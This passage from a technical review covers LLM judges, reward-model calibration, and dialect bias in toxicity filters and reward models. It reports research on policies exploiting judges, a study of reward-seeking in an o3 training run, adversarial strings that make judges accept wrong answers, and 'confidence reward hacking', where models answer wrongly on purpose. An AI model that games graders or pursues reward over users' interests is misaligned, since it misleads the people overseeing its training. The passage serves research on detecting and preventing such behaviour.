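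Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it would have been if their errors were independent. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected with independent errors. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Ambiguity isn't the main cause, although some of these items are ambiguous and the majority label may not be the only reasonable answer. The panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Mixing judges from different developers doesn't help much either. The two judges with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60.

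When many judges share an error, a response that triggers it gets a high score from all of them, which makes the error especially useful to a policy in training. A shared error may explain why GPT-4.1 gave high ratings to responses optimized against a Qwen judge.

### Policies that act on what they believe graders want

A policy could exploit a judge without any idea that a judge exists, simply because training makes high-scoring responses more common. It could also learn something more general, which is to work out what its grader wants and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking. Their study, by OpenAI and the research organization Apollo Research, measures it as follows:

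1. Pick two interchangeable behaviors, such as two ways of writing a loop in Python, here called X and Y.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on invented articles and textbooks according to which graders reward X and users prefer Y.
3. Fine-tune a second copy on matching documents with the preferences reversed.
4. Subtract the second copy's rate of X from the first copy's rate.

If the first copy uses X in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favor. A model that favors users' preferences would have a negative gap. The conflict between the grader's preference and someone else's matters because a model told only that graders like X might reasonably infer that users like it too.

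They applied the method to several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favor tended to grow over the run. When the documents set other parties against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed near zero. Late in training, the model's willingness to break a promise in order to finish a task also depended heavily on whether it believed graders reward honesty or completion.

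As a check, they measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The o3 result comes from a single run and concerns graders in general, so it doesn't show that the policies in the Meta and Yale study were reasoning about their judges. But it suggests that correcting a judge may not be enough, because a reward-seeking policy might update its beliefs about what earns a reward and keep pursuing the reward.

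### Remedies

A rubric lists the criteria for judging an answer to a particular prompt. In the Meta and Yale study, the labeler wrote a rubric for every prompt. The rubrics raised the agreement of an untrained judge with 14 billion parameters from 41.7 to 60.9 and helped the trained version slightly. They did not stop policies from exploiting the judge.

A judge may apply a rubric wrongly, or the rubric may leave out something important. A better judge solves only the first problem. Gupta and Joshi describe training on medical questions with a weak judge, where the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. But judges that saw no rubric still preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, so answers that satisfied the rubric could be worse overall.

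There is more evidence that longer reasoning helps, but it has a major limitation. Liu and colleagues trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned for an average of 43, 200 or 982 tokens. Agreement with the labeler rose from 79.9 to 86.0 and 89.3, and the labeler gave higher ratings to policies trained with the judges that reasoned longer. Those ratings came from the same labeler that the policies had learned to mislead, so they don't show that the responses were better. Reasoning also takes a lot of compute, and the judges ran on as many GPUs as the training did. Comparing pairs takes even more, because eight responses form 28 pairs. Training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long.

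Asking the judges in Kohli's panel to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The panel's effective number of independent votes fell from 2.18 to 1.94, and its accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. Developers therefore can't assume that the benefits of longer reasoning and larger panels will add together.

Kohli tried weighting a panel's judges by their accuracy and estimating each one's typical mistakes, but the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. More varied judges would help more. Halving their average correlation to 0.20 would make nine judges worth about 3.5 independent votes, but it is not clear how to build such judges. Gupta and Joshi report that a method designed to account for shared errors beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but nobody has tested it in reinforcement learning. Even a panel worth two independent votes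 might make it harder for a policy to find exploits, so panels may help more in training than their accuracy on fixed questions suggests, though this is also untested.

Retraining the judge is the most direct response to the drift in a policy's outputs, and it has worked against known exploits. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers searched for short pieces of text that made a judge accept wrong answers, then trained the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of wrong answers accepted fell from 655 to 42. Across two datasets, the retrained judge also prevented all eight collapses that the original had caused. But a new search found other pieces of text that made the retrained judges accept 9% to 31% of wrong answers.

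Retraining a judge on the policy's own outputs also requires correct labels, which have to come from a person or model that the policy hasn't already learned to mislead. In the Meta and Yale study, the obvious source of new labels was gpt-oss-120b, but it gave the refusals top marks. A judge retrained on its labels would learn to reward the refusals more reliably.

People can check at least a sample of the responses themselves. Liu and colleagues found the invented rules by reading responses, although the scores had given them no reason for suspicion. Some of this reading can be automated. Gupta and Joshi cite an auditing agent that examined training runs without access to the judge and flagged all six runs in which the policy had exploited the judge.

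## Overconfidence in reward models and in the models they train

A reward model is overconfident if, for example, it predicts that 90% of people will prefer one response to another when only 70% do. A policy is overconfident if its stated confidence is 90% for answers that are right only 70% of the time. These problems need separate measurements, because a reward model that predicts people's choices perfectly can still train an overconfident policy if people like confident answers.

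### How well calibrated reward models are

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each test item they used has a prompt and four responses, one of them correct. To turn four scores into probabilities, they used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options:

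P(response i is best) = e^(rᵢ) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃) + e^(r₄))

Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. (The published formula divides the raw scores, without exponentiating them. This would give negative probabilities for some negative scores, so r there presumably stands for the exponentiated score.) The paper then pools all four probabilities from every prompt and computes the ECE over ten bins of equal width.

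Pooling the predictions for all responses makes overconfidence look smaller. Suppose a reward model always gives its top-scored response a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, and the top-scored response is correct 70% of the time. The gap between probability and accuracy is 0.27 for the top-scored responses. The others are each correct 10% of the time, a gap of 0.09. Top-scored responses make up a quarter of the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.25 × 0.27 + 0.75 × 0.09 = 0.135, half the gap for the top-scored responses. A reward model that gave every response 0.25 would have an ECE of zero but couldn't rank the responses.

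The ten best-calibrated reward models, which included Skywork models, also tended to be accurate. Calibration correlated most strongly with the overall leaderboard score. Among the categories, the correlation was strongest for safety and for "focus", which tests whether a reward model notices off-topic answers. It was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that this is because quality is more gradual in safety and focus, whereas one small slip can make a mathematical answer completely wrong.

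These results measure agreement with an answer key, not with people. If 60% of people prefer the response that the benchmark marks as correct, a reward model that gives that response a 0.6 probability of being preferred matches people's preferences but looks underconfident on the benchmark. Thies and colleagues leave the effect of miscalibration on training to future work.

### When the size of a score matters

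By one argument, this effect should be zero. Sun and colleagues point out that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because any increasing function of the true reward has the same best response. They compare reward models to other neural classifiers, which people use for their accuracy even though they are overconfident. They also propose replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with an ordinary classifier that labels each response separately as a winner or a loser, and using its raw output as the reward.

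The argument is correct for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores.

When training uses a KL penalty, an overconfident reward model can distort the policy even if it ranks responses correctly. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, and the starting policy writes them equally often. A calibrated reward model scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.5, ideal training multiplies the odds of A by 2.25, so the policy writes A 69% of the time. An overconfident reward model that predicts 90% of people prefer A scores it higher by 2.20. Training then multiplies the odds by 81, and the policy writes A 99% of the time. Both reward models rank A first, but training on the overconfident one nearly eliminates B, which 40% of people prefer.

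Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so if every score gap is too large by the same factor, the developer can correct this by raising β by that factor. But a single β can't correct a reward model that is overconfident about medical advice and well calibrated about code. Flipped labels shrink score gaps unevenly, and a single β can't undo that either.

GRPO is a partial exception because it divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, so doubling every score leaves the normalized scores unchanged. Other changes that preserve the order of the scores can still affect training. Four responses with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 get normalized scores of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. If the top score is 9 instead of 3, they become −0.85, −0.57, −0.28 and +1.70, and training now makes the second-best response less likely. The division also discards useful information about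 how far apart the scores were. Scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 get the same normalized scores as 0, 1, 2 and 3, although the reward model rated the four responses almost equally.

When rewards are added together, overconfidence in one reward model can change which response is selected, even in best-of-n. Suppose a safety reward favors response A by 1.0 and a helpfulness reward favors response B by 0.8, so the sum favors A by 0.2. If the helpfulness model is overconfident and doubles its gaps, the sum favors B by 0.6, although neither model's ranking has changed.

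Overconfidence also makes thresholds unreliable. Suppose a developer lets a reward model label new preference pairs and sends a pair to people only when the predicted probability is below 0.9. If the model's 0.9 predictions are right 70% of the time, three in ten of those labels are wrong, when the developer expected one in ten. A fixed threshold on the score itself is even less reliable. Training usually compares responses to the same prompt, so a score of 3 could mean an excellent response to one prompt and a poor response to another. Sun and colleagues recommend also comparing responses to different prompts, because such responses differ more in quality, which makes the labels more reliable. These comparisons would also put scores for different prompts on a common scale.

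So the formulas show that calibration can matter, but not how much it matters in practice.

### Calibration to people who disagree

Even a perfectly calibrated reward model has a limitation when people disagree. It can predict a 60-40 split, but a policy that training pushes hard toward its scores will write the majority's choice almost every time. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose training several reward models that disagree about as often as people do. If 60% of people prefer A to B, reward models with 60% of the total weight should also prefer A. A set of reward models is ε-pairwise calibrated if

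average of (share of reward models preferring A − share of people preferring A)² ≤ ε

over prompts and pairs of responses. The developer trains one policy on each reward model. A product could then show users several answers, let them choose the policy that suits them, or pick a policy at random according to the weights.

This approach can represent the circular majorities that no single set of scores can reproduce. In the earlier example, B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each two-thirds of the time. Three equally weighted reward models with the rankings B-A-C, A-C-B and C-B-A match all three results exactly.

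Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed is at most proportional to 1/ε, however many people there are. A small poll can represent a large country for a similar reason. If k reward models each copied the preferences of a randomly chosen person, the average squared error would be at most 1/(4k), so 25 reward models would be enough for an error of 0.01. The proof shows that such a set exists but doesn't give a fast way to find it. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt.

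In practice, the reward models are trained one at a time. The first learns to predict the share of annotators who preferred each response. Each later model learns to correct the existing set's remaining errors, and the algorithm then recomputes all the weights. The experiments tested sets of up to eight models built on Llama-3-8B, using four datasets with several ratings per pair. The majority's average share of the ratings ranged from 63% in MultiPref to 84% in a dataset of Reddit summaries. Two to four reward models were enough to beat the best possible single ranking on new prompts, and the gains tapered off at around six.

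The single ranking is an easy baseline to beat, though, because it counts as predicting that everyone agrees. For a pair that splits 63 to 37, its squared error is 0.37², or 0.14. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict 0.63 and have no error. The experiment therefore doesn't show that several reward models predict disagreement better than one calibrated model would. The advantage of the set is that each member can train a different policy. Halpern and colleagues tested this only indirectly, by checking that the reward models ranked new responses differently. One of the four datasets used scores from models instead of human annotators.

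The method needs data on how annotators' votes split, which developers often throw away. Many preference datasets record only the majority's choice, so a 51-49 split looks the same as unanimous agreement. Even when all the votes are kept, the observed split is noisy if there are few annotators. With four annotators and a true split of 63-37, the observed share has an average squared error of about 0.06 from chance alone. Halpern and colleagues add that matching the population isn't always the right goal, and that a neutral answer may be better on highly contested questions.

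### Reward models that favor confident answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence, in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, that reward models can also distort the policy's own confidence. They took responses from the original RewardBench and added a line stating a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), on a scale explained in the prompt. They then had reward models compare two copies of the same response that differed only in this line.

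The reward models consistently favored the copy with high stated confidence, even for responses that the benchmark marks as worse, where low confidence would have been more appropriate. High stated confidence was therefore acting as a spurious feature. When the better response had low stated confidence and the worse one had high, the reward models chose the worse response much more often than before. In later tests by Fein and colleagues, all five reward models gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty, which suggests that the bias persists in newer models.

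It is less clear whether training passes this bias on. Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse, but their results for Llama3-8B are mixed. The table gives the ECE of the model's stated confidence when it reasoned step by step before answering. For the last column, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts also asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's preference for high confidence could affect training directly.

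| Test | Before PPO | After ordinary PPO | After PPO with confidence questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Science questions | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Counting objects | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

Ordinary PPO raised the ECE only on TruthfulQA. But a lower ECE doesn't mean that the model became less confident. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, so average confidence would have risen from about 98% to nearly 100%. The ECE fell because accuracy rose much more than confidence, which was already close to the maximum.

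The evidence of harm is clearer for training with confidence questions. On the common-sense questions, accuracy rose only from 71% to 72%, while the implied average confidence rose from 90% to 98%. The chance that a right answer came with more confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.62 to 0.56, where 0.50 is no better than guessing.

Leng and colleagues tested two remedies. One continues training the reward model on pairs of identical responses, teaching it to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The other, called PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence line, scores the rest of the response and adds

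2 × (score − running average of scores) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A response that scores 1 point above the average and states 0.9 gains 0.8 points, while one that scores 1 point below and states 0.9 loses 0.8. With PPO-C, the ECE was 0.12 on the common-sense questions, 0.33 on TruthfulQA and 0.38 on professional knowledge, lower than in any column of the table.

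Both remedies kept performance on general chat benchmarks close to that of ordinary PPO. But the PPO-C formula rewards extreme confidence rather than accurate probabilities. The reward is always highest at 100% confidence for a response whose expected score is even slightly above average, and at 0% for one whose expected score is slightly below average.

### Rewards based on the Brier score

When a verifier can check the answers, a better formula uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Damani and colleagues subtract this score from the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model states confidence c, its reward is 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one.

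Suppose the answer is right with probability p. The expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × c² = 2pc − c²

The expected reward is highest at c = p, so the policy does best by stating its true chance of being right. A reward with this property is a proper scoring rule. At c = p the expected reward is p², which grows with p, so the policy also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

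The relative weight of the two parts matters. If the Brier score counts double, the expected reward at c = p becomes p × (2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0, so on questions this hard the policy does better by answering wrongly on purpose. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and derives general conditions for avoiding it.

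They then trained small models with different rewards. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's percentage accuracy on reading questions from which they had randomly removed two of the source texts, making some questions very hard to answer.

| Reward | If right | If wrong | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
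| Correctness and double Brier score | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 1 + log c | log(1 − c) | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Brier score only | −(1 − c)² | −c² | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the double Brier score, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. In some runs, the model ended up giving answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the logarithmic score, giving up earns a higher expected reward than trying whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%, and accuracy fell further.

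The theory didn't predict every result. On BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, the double Brier score did almost no damage, even on hard problems that the model solved only 32% of the time. On another set, DeepMath, it reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Training can reinforce giving up only after the policy has tried it and earned more reward, which may explain some of the difference. Another reward, which is safe according to the theory, cut accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%.

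Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. Across Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B, the trained models' confidence generally shifted in the intended direction, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many answers had an invalid format. Models trained on correctness alone were the most overconfident. That reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so it neither encourages overconfidence nor corrects the confidence that a model starts with or picks up during training. On BigMath, the model trained with the ordinary Brier reward was well calibrated.

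All these rewards train the policy to match its confidence to how often the verifier accepts its answers, even when the verifier is wrong. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. On questions that the policy gets right 90% of the time, the verifier accepts 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73% of its answers. The policy would therefore get the highest expected reward by stating 73% confidence, although it is right 90% of the time.

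### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward can push a policy's weights in opposing directions. They consider a policy that is overconfident on average but more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Training for accuracy makes right answers more common, which raises average confidence. Training for calibration pushes average confidence down, and it can do this by making high-confidence answers less common, even though those answers are more often right.

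The second half of this argument is convincing, but the derivation in the first half holds fixed the accuracy that confidence is supposed to match, although training for accuracy raises it. Suppose 40% of answers are right, and the policy states 95% confidence in right answers and 85% in wrong ones. Average confidence is 89%, which is 49 points too high. If training raises accuracy to 50% and each kind of answer keeps its stated confidence, average confidence rises to 90%, and the gap shrinks to 40 points. Moving probability from wrong answers to right ones always raises accuracy by at least as much as it raises average confidence, because the confidence stated in right and wrong answers can't differ by more than 100 points.

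Their own results fit this pattern. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO and tested it on five sets of competition problems. Average accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4% when the model had to state its confidence, and the ECE of that confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.372. But stated confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, as the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.61 to 0.53. Ma and colleagues' evidence that GRPO increases overconfidence comes from a different measure of confidence, computed from the probabilities of the tokens in each response. On one set, the average of this measure rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

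Their solution, DCPO, has the policy write its reasoning and answer first, then a special marker, then its confidence. The reward for correctness changes only how the policy writes the answer, and a separate reward changes only how it writes the confidence. The second reward is

−|stated confidence − target|

where the target mixes the correctness of that answer with the share of correct answers in its GRPO group. If two of eight answers are right and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 0.625 for a right answer and 0.125 for a wrong one. The group's share is a steadier signal than a single verdict of 1 or 0.

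| Training method | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 0.435 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 57.4 | 0.372 |
| GRPO with a Brier score in the reward | 56.5 | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8 | 0.128 |

DCPO did best on both measures. When Ma and colleagues kept its two rewards but let each affect the whole response, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE rose to 0.258. This is good evidence that separating the rewards helps.

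It is less clear how much the Brier reward lowers accuracy. When both models had to state their confidence, it lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points compared with GRPO. It did better on three of the five sets and worse on two, both from the AIME competition. The largest loss was 7 points on AIME 2024, which is only about two of its 30 problems. On three programming benchmarks, the Brier reward led to accuracy 1 to 5 points lower than GRPO's. Tan and colleagues, who used smaller models, found little loss of accuracy from essentially the same reward.

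Tan and colleagues also object that DCPO's confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule. If the target were just 1 or 0, a policy that was 60% sure would get the highest reward by stating 100%. Including the group's share in the target reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

### Calibration after training toward sycophancy

A reward for agreeing with users could also damage calibration, since it can teach a model to endorse claims it would otherwise rate as unlikely. Sahoo (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*. In GRPO training, the model received +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words that express certainty. A second copy learned from ordinary questions with correct answers.

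Sahoo then tested the models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, covering mathematics, biology, physics, history and moral scenarios. The ECE was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the copy trained on correct answers and 0.103 for the sycophantic one. A difference as large as that between the original and sycophantic models would arise by chance about 38% of the time, so the experiment found no clear effect, although the paper's title suggests one.

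The experiment was also a weak test. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and 750 training steps may have been too few to change this. The reward for certainty depended on the model's wording, but Sahoo measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to options A to D. A model could learn to sound certain without changing those probabilities. Ordinary exam questions contain no user opinion to agree with, so they may not trigger the behavior that training rewarded.

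## African American English in toxicity filters and reward models

Averages such as accuracy and ECE can hide errors that fall mostly on one group of people. Errors on African American English (AAE) are a well-studied example. AAE is a dialect with its own pronunciation and grammar, in which speakers can leave out "is", as in "she nice". It is common among African Americans, though not all of them use it and some other people do. Researchers first found that toxicity classifiers, which label text as offensive or abusive, flagged harmless AAE too often. They then found that language models built with such classifiers got worse at AAE. Studies of reward models began later, and their results are less clear.

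### Labels that depend on dialect

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two widely used collections of tweets that crowd-workers had labeled for toxicity. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using a model built from US census data on race and 60 million tweets with known locations. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the other.

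They then trained a classifier on each collection. The table gives percentages for test tweets, with the crowd-workers' labels counted as correct. "None" is the label for ordinary tweets.

| Training data | Dialect | Accuracy | Wrongly labeled offensive or abusive | Wrongly labeled "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | AAE | 94.3 | 46.3 | 1.1 |
| 25,000 tweets | White-aligned English | 87.5 | 9.0 | 7.9 |
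| 100,000 tweets | AAE | 81.4 | 26.0 | 4.2 |
| 100,000 tweets | White-aligned English | 82.7 | 4.5 | 30.5 |

The first classifier was more accurate on AAE, yet it wrongly flagged AAE tweets five times as often. Both can be true only if very few of the AAE test tweets had a label other than "offensive". The classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of those few tweets, but its total error rate on AAE was only 5.7%, so they made up at most about 12% of the AAE test tweets. A classifier can score well on such a collection by flagging nearly everything in AAE.

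These error rates can't reveal mistakes in the labels. To test the labels, Sap and colleagues asked new workers to rate 1,351 tweets. Without extra information, workers said an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings. The share fell to 33.1% when workers saw the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. The tweets were the same, so the labels depended partly on what workers knew about the speaker. This doesn't settle which labels are right, since some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

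*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes a study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. These errors are systematic, so collecting more labels from the same annotators would not remove them.

Newer tests show that filters can also err in the opposite direction, by missing more harmful prompts in AAE than in standard English. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters that screen prompts for image generators, using 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts that GPT-5.4 rewrote in AAE and four other dialects. OpenAI's Moderation API caught 26.9% of the harmful prompts in AAE, slightly fewer than the 30.0% it caught in standard English. NSFW-T, an open-source filter, flagged more prompts of both kinds in AAE,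 much as if its threshold were lower for that dialect. It flagged 32.4% of the harmless prompts in AAE and 15.6% in standard English, and 88.1% of the harmful ones in AAE compared with 71.6%.

Unfamiliar text alone doesn't explain the gaps. Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until a separate model rated them as different from the originals as the dialect versions were. The typos did not have the same effect as the dialects. Retraining NSFW-T's underlying network on equal amounts of each dialect removed the penalty. When the training set was unbalanced, most of the benefit came from drawing equally from every group at each training step. The worst-group method that Sagawa and colleagues had used on Waterbirds added little.

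### From toxicity filters to language models

Developers have used toxicity classifiers to make language models less offensive, a process called detoxification. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tried four methods on GPT-2 medium, all based on the same labeled comments:

- **Fine-tuning** trains the model further on nontoxic comments.
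- **PPLM** adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes, in the direction that a toxicity classifier favors.
- **GeDi** combines the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on nontoxic text.
- **Filtering** generates ten continuations and keeps the one that a classifier rates least toxic, which is best-of-n with n = 10.

Only fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The other methods change what the finished model writes.

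Xu and colleagues measured the damage from detoxification with perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. They used nontoxic AAE tweets and standard English versions of the same tweets. Detoxification raised perplexity on both, but more on AAE. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on standard English. With GeDi at its strongest tested setting, the ratio was almost 400. Detoxification also did more damage on tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim" than on standard English tweets. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 4.3 on the former and by 2.1 on the latter.

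Crowd-workers compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 AAE prompts and 50 standard ones with the original GPT-2's. Here too, the detoxified models did worse on the AAE prompts, in topic, fluency and style. Workers preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic only half as often with AAE prompts as with standard ones.

Xu and colleagues blame the damage on spurious patterns in the toxicity data. Annotators misjudge AAE as toxic, and toxic comments often target minorities, so both AAE and the names of minority groups are correlated with the label "toxic". A method that steers a model away from toxicity therefore steers it away from these too. This explanation is plausible, but they did not repeat the experiment with unbiased labels. Part of the damage may have come from training on online comments and testing on tweets, if AAE tweets differ from the comments more than tweets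 in standard English do.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter language models on a large collection of web pages after removing documents that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold left 22% of the documents. According to the same classifier, the chance that a model wrote at least one toxic text in 25 unprompted attempts fell from 16% to 4%.

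Filtering raised the model's loss on every kind of text tested, but more on AAE tweets than on white-aligned ones. The loss on AAE tweets was already higher before filtering (5.53 compared with 4.77), probably because AAE made up only 0.07% of the documents. Filtering also created new gaps. The unfiltered model predicted text about actresses and actors almost equally well, but the filtered models did worse on text about actresses. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it.

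The strictest filter also removed most of the training data, and the model trained on what remained predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model with a third as many parameters. Losing that much data may reduce accuracy most on rare kinds of text, even if the documents are removed at random. Training a model on a random 22% of the documents would show how much of the uneven damage came from which documents the classifier removed.

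Loss can also understate the damage. Suppose a filter on a model's outputs makes every text about actresses 100 times less likely. The loss on a 100-token text rises by only log(100)/100 = 0.046 per token, although the model has almost stopped writing about actresses. Welbl and colleagues prove a general version of this result and warn that a small loss gap does not imply a small bias.

The classifier's bias affected the evaluation too. Perspective API flagged at least one continuation from the most strictly filtered model as toxic for 22% of AAE prompts, compared with 14% of white-aligned prompts. Human raters saw no clear difference, with average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the same model continued a standard set of prompts, 30.2% of the continuations that Perspective API scored as toxic contained the word "gay". A developer who kept lowering the automatic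 score would mostly have removed harmless text.

Developers still filter web text automatically. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a study by Deas and colleagues which found that quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English (AAE) from training data.

### Reward models and translated responses

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) looked for the same gap in 17 reward models with roughly 2 to 20 billion parameters. They took 1,843 preference pairs from the original RewardBench, leaving out those with code, and used a set of rules to translate the prompts and responses into AAE. Some rules change grammar, for example by dropping "is", and others change spelling to reflect pronunciation.

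All 17 reward models ranked the translated pairs less accurately, by 1 to 7 percentage points and by 4 on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, a user asks for their partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher in standard English, but in AAE it scored the answer "1234" higher.

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of matching texts in the two dialects. They averaged the score difference for each of the 17 reward models, and the table shows the range of those averages in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that standard English scored higher.

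| Texts compared | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark responses and their translations | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| Responses in each dialect to a standard prompt | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Responses in each dialect to an AAE prompt | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Texts written by people, without prompts | −0.65 | 0.34 |

All 17 reward models preferred responses in standard English even when the user wrote in AAE. The preference was nearly as strong as when the user wrote in standard English. Training on such scores would push a policy toward answering everyone in standard English. For example, a policy might answer 10% of AAE prompts in AAE, and the reward model might score those answers 0.2 points lower than equally good ones in standard English. At β = 0.1, ideal training would then divide the odds of an AAE answer by e² = 7.4, reducing the share to about 1.5%.

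It is less clear that this would be bad for users. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used AAE less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. The drop in accuracy is more worrying, because it means the reward models were worse at recognizing a safe or helpful answer.

However, the translations may exaggerate both effects. In published examples, "the" becomes "deh" and "diversity" becomes "divusity". AAE-speaking linguistics students rated social media posts translated with these methods 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. A reward model that penalizes misspellings would give such text low scores even if it did not penalize AAE itself.

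The results for texts written by people strengthen this suspicion. The test used 2,365 pairs of texts, mostly tweets, each with an AAE original and a version that people had rewritten in standard English. Nine reward models scored the AAE versions significantly higher, six scored the standard English versions higher, and two showed no clear difference. But this test has its own weakness, since reward models normally score responses to prompts, and these texts were not responses to prompts.

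One likely cause of the lower accuracy is a lack of AAE examples in the public preference datasets used to train these reward models. A dialect classifier gave AAE an average probability of 5% to 8% in those datasets, compared with 39% for the AAE texts written by people.

### Reward models and prompts in AAE

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), a later study, found no consistent penalty for AAE prompts. It tested ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,200 reasoning problems, each written in both standard English and AAE. The models scored the same correct answer to both versions, so only the dialect of the prompt changed.

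For eight of the ten reward models, the average score difference was statistically significant, but its direction varied. Averaged over the reward models, answers to the standard English version scored 0.43 points higher on algorithm problems, while answers to the AAE version scored 0.08 points higher on logic and 0.14 higher on planning. Mathematics showed no clear difference. These effects were all small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. The starting model also mattered, since a reward model built on the base version of Llama 8B favored standard English by 0.41 points and one built on the instruction-tuned version favored AAE by 0.19.

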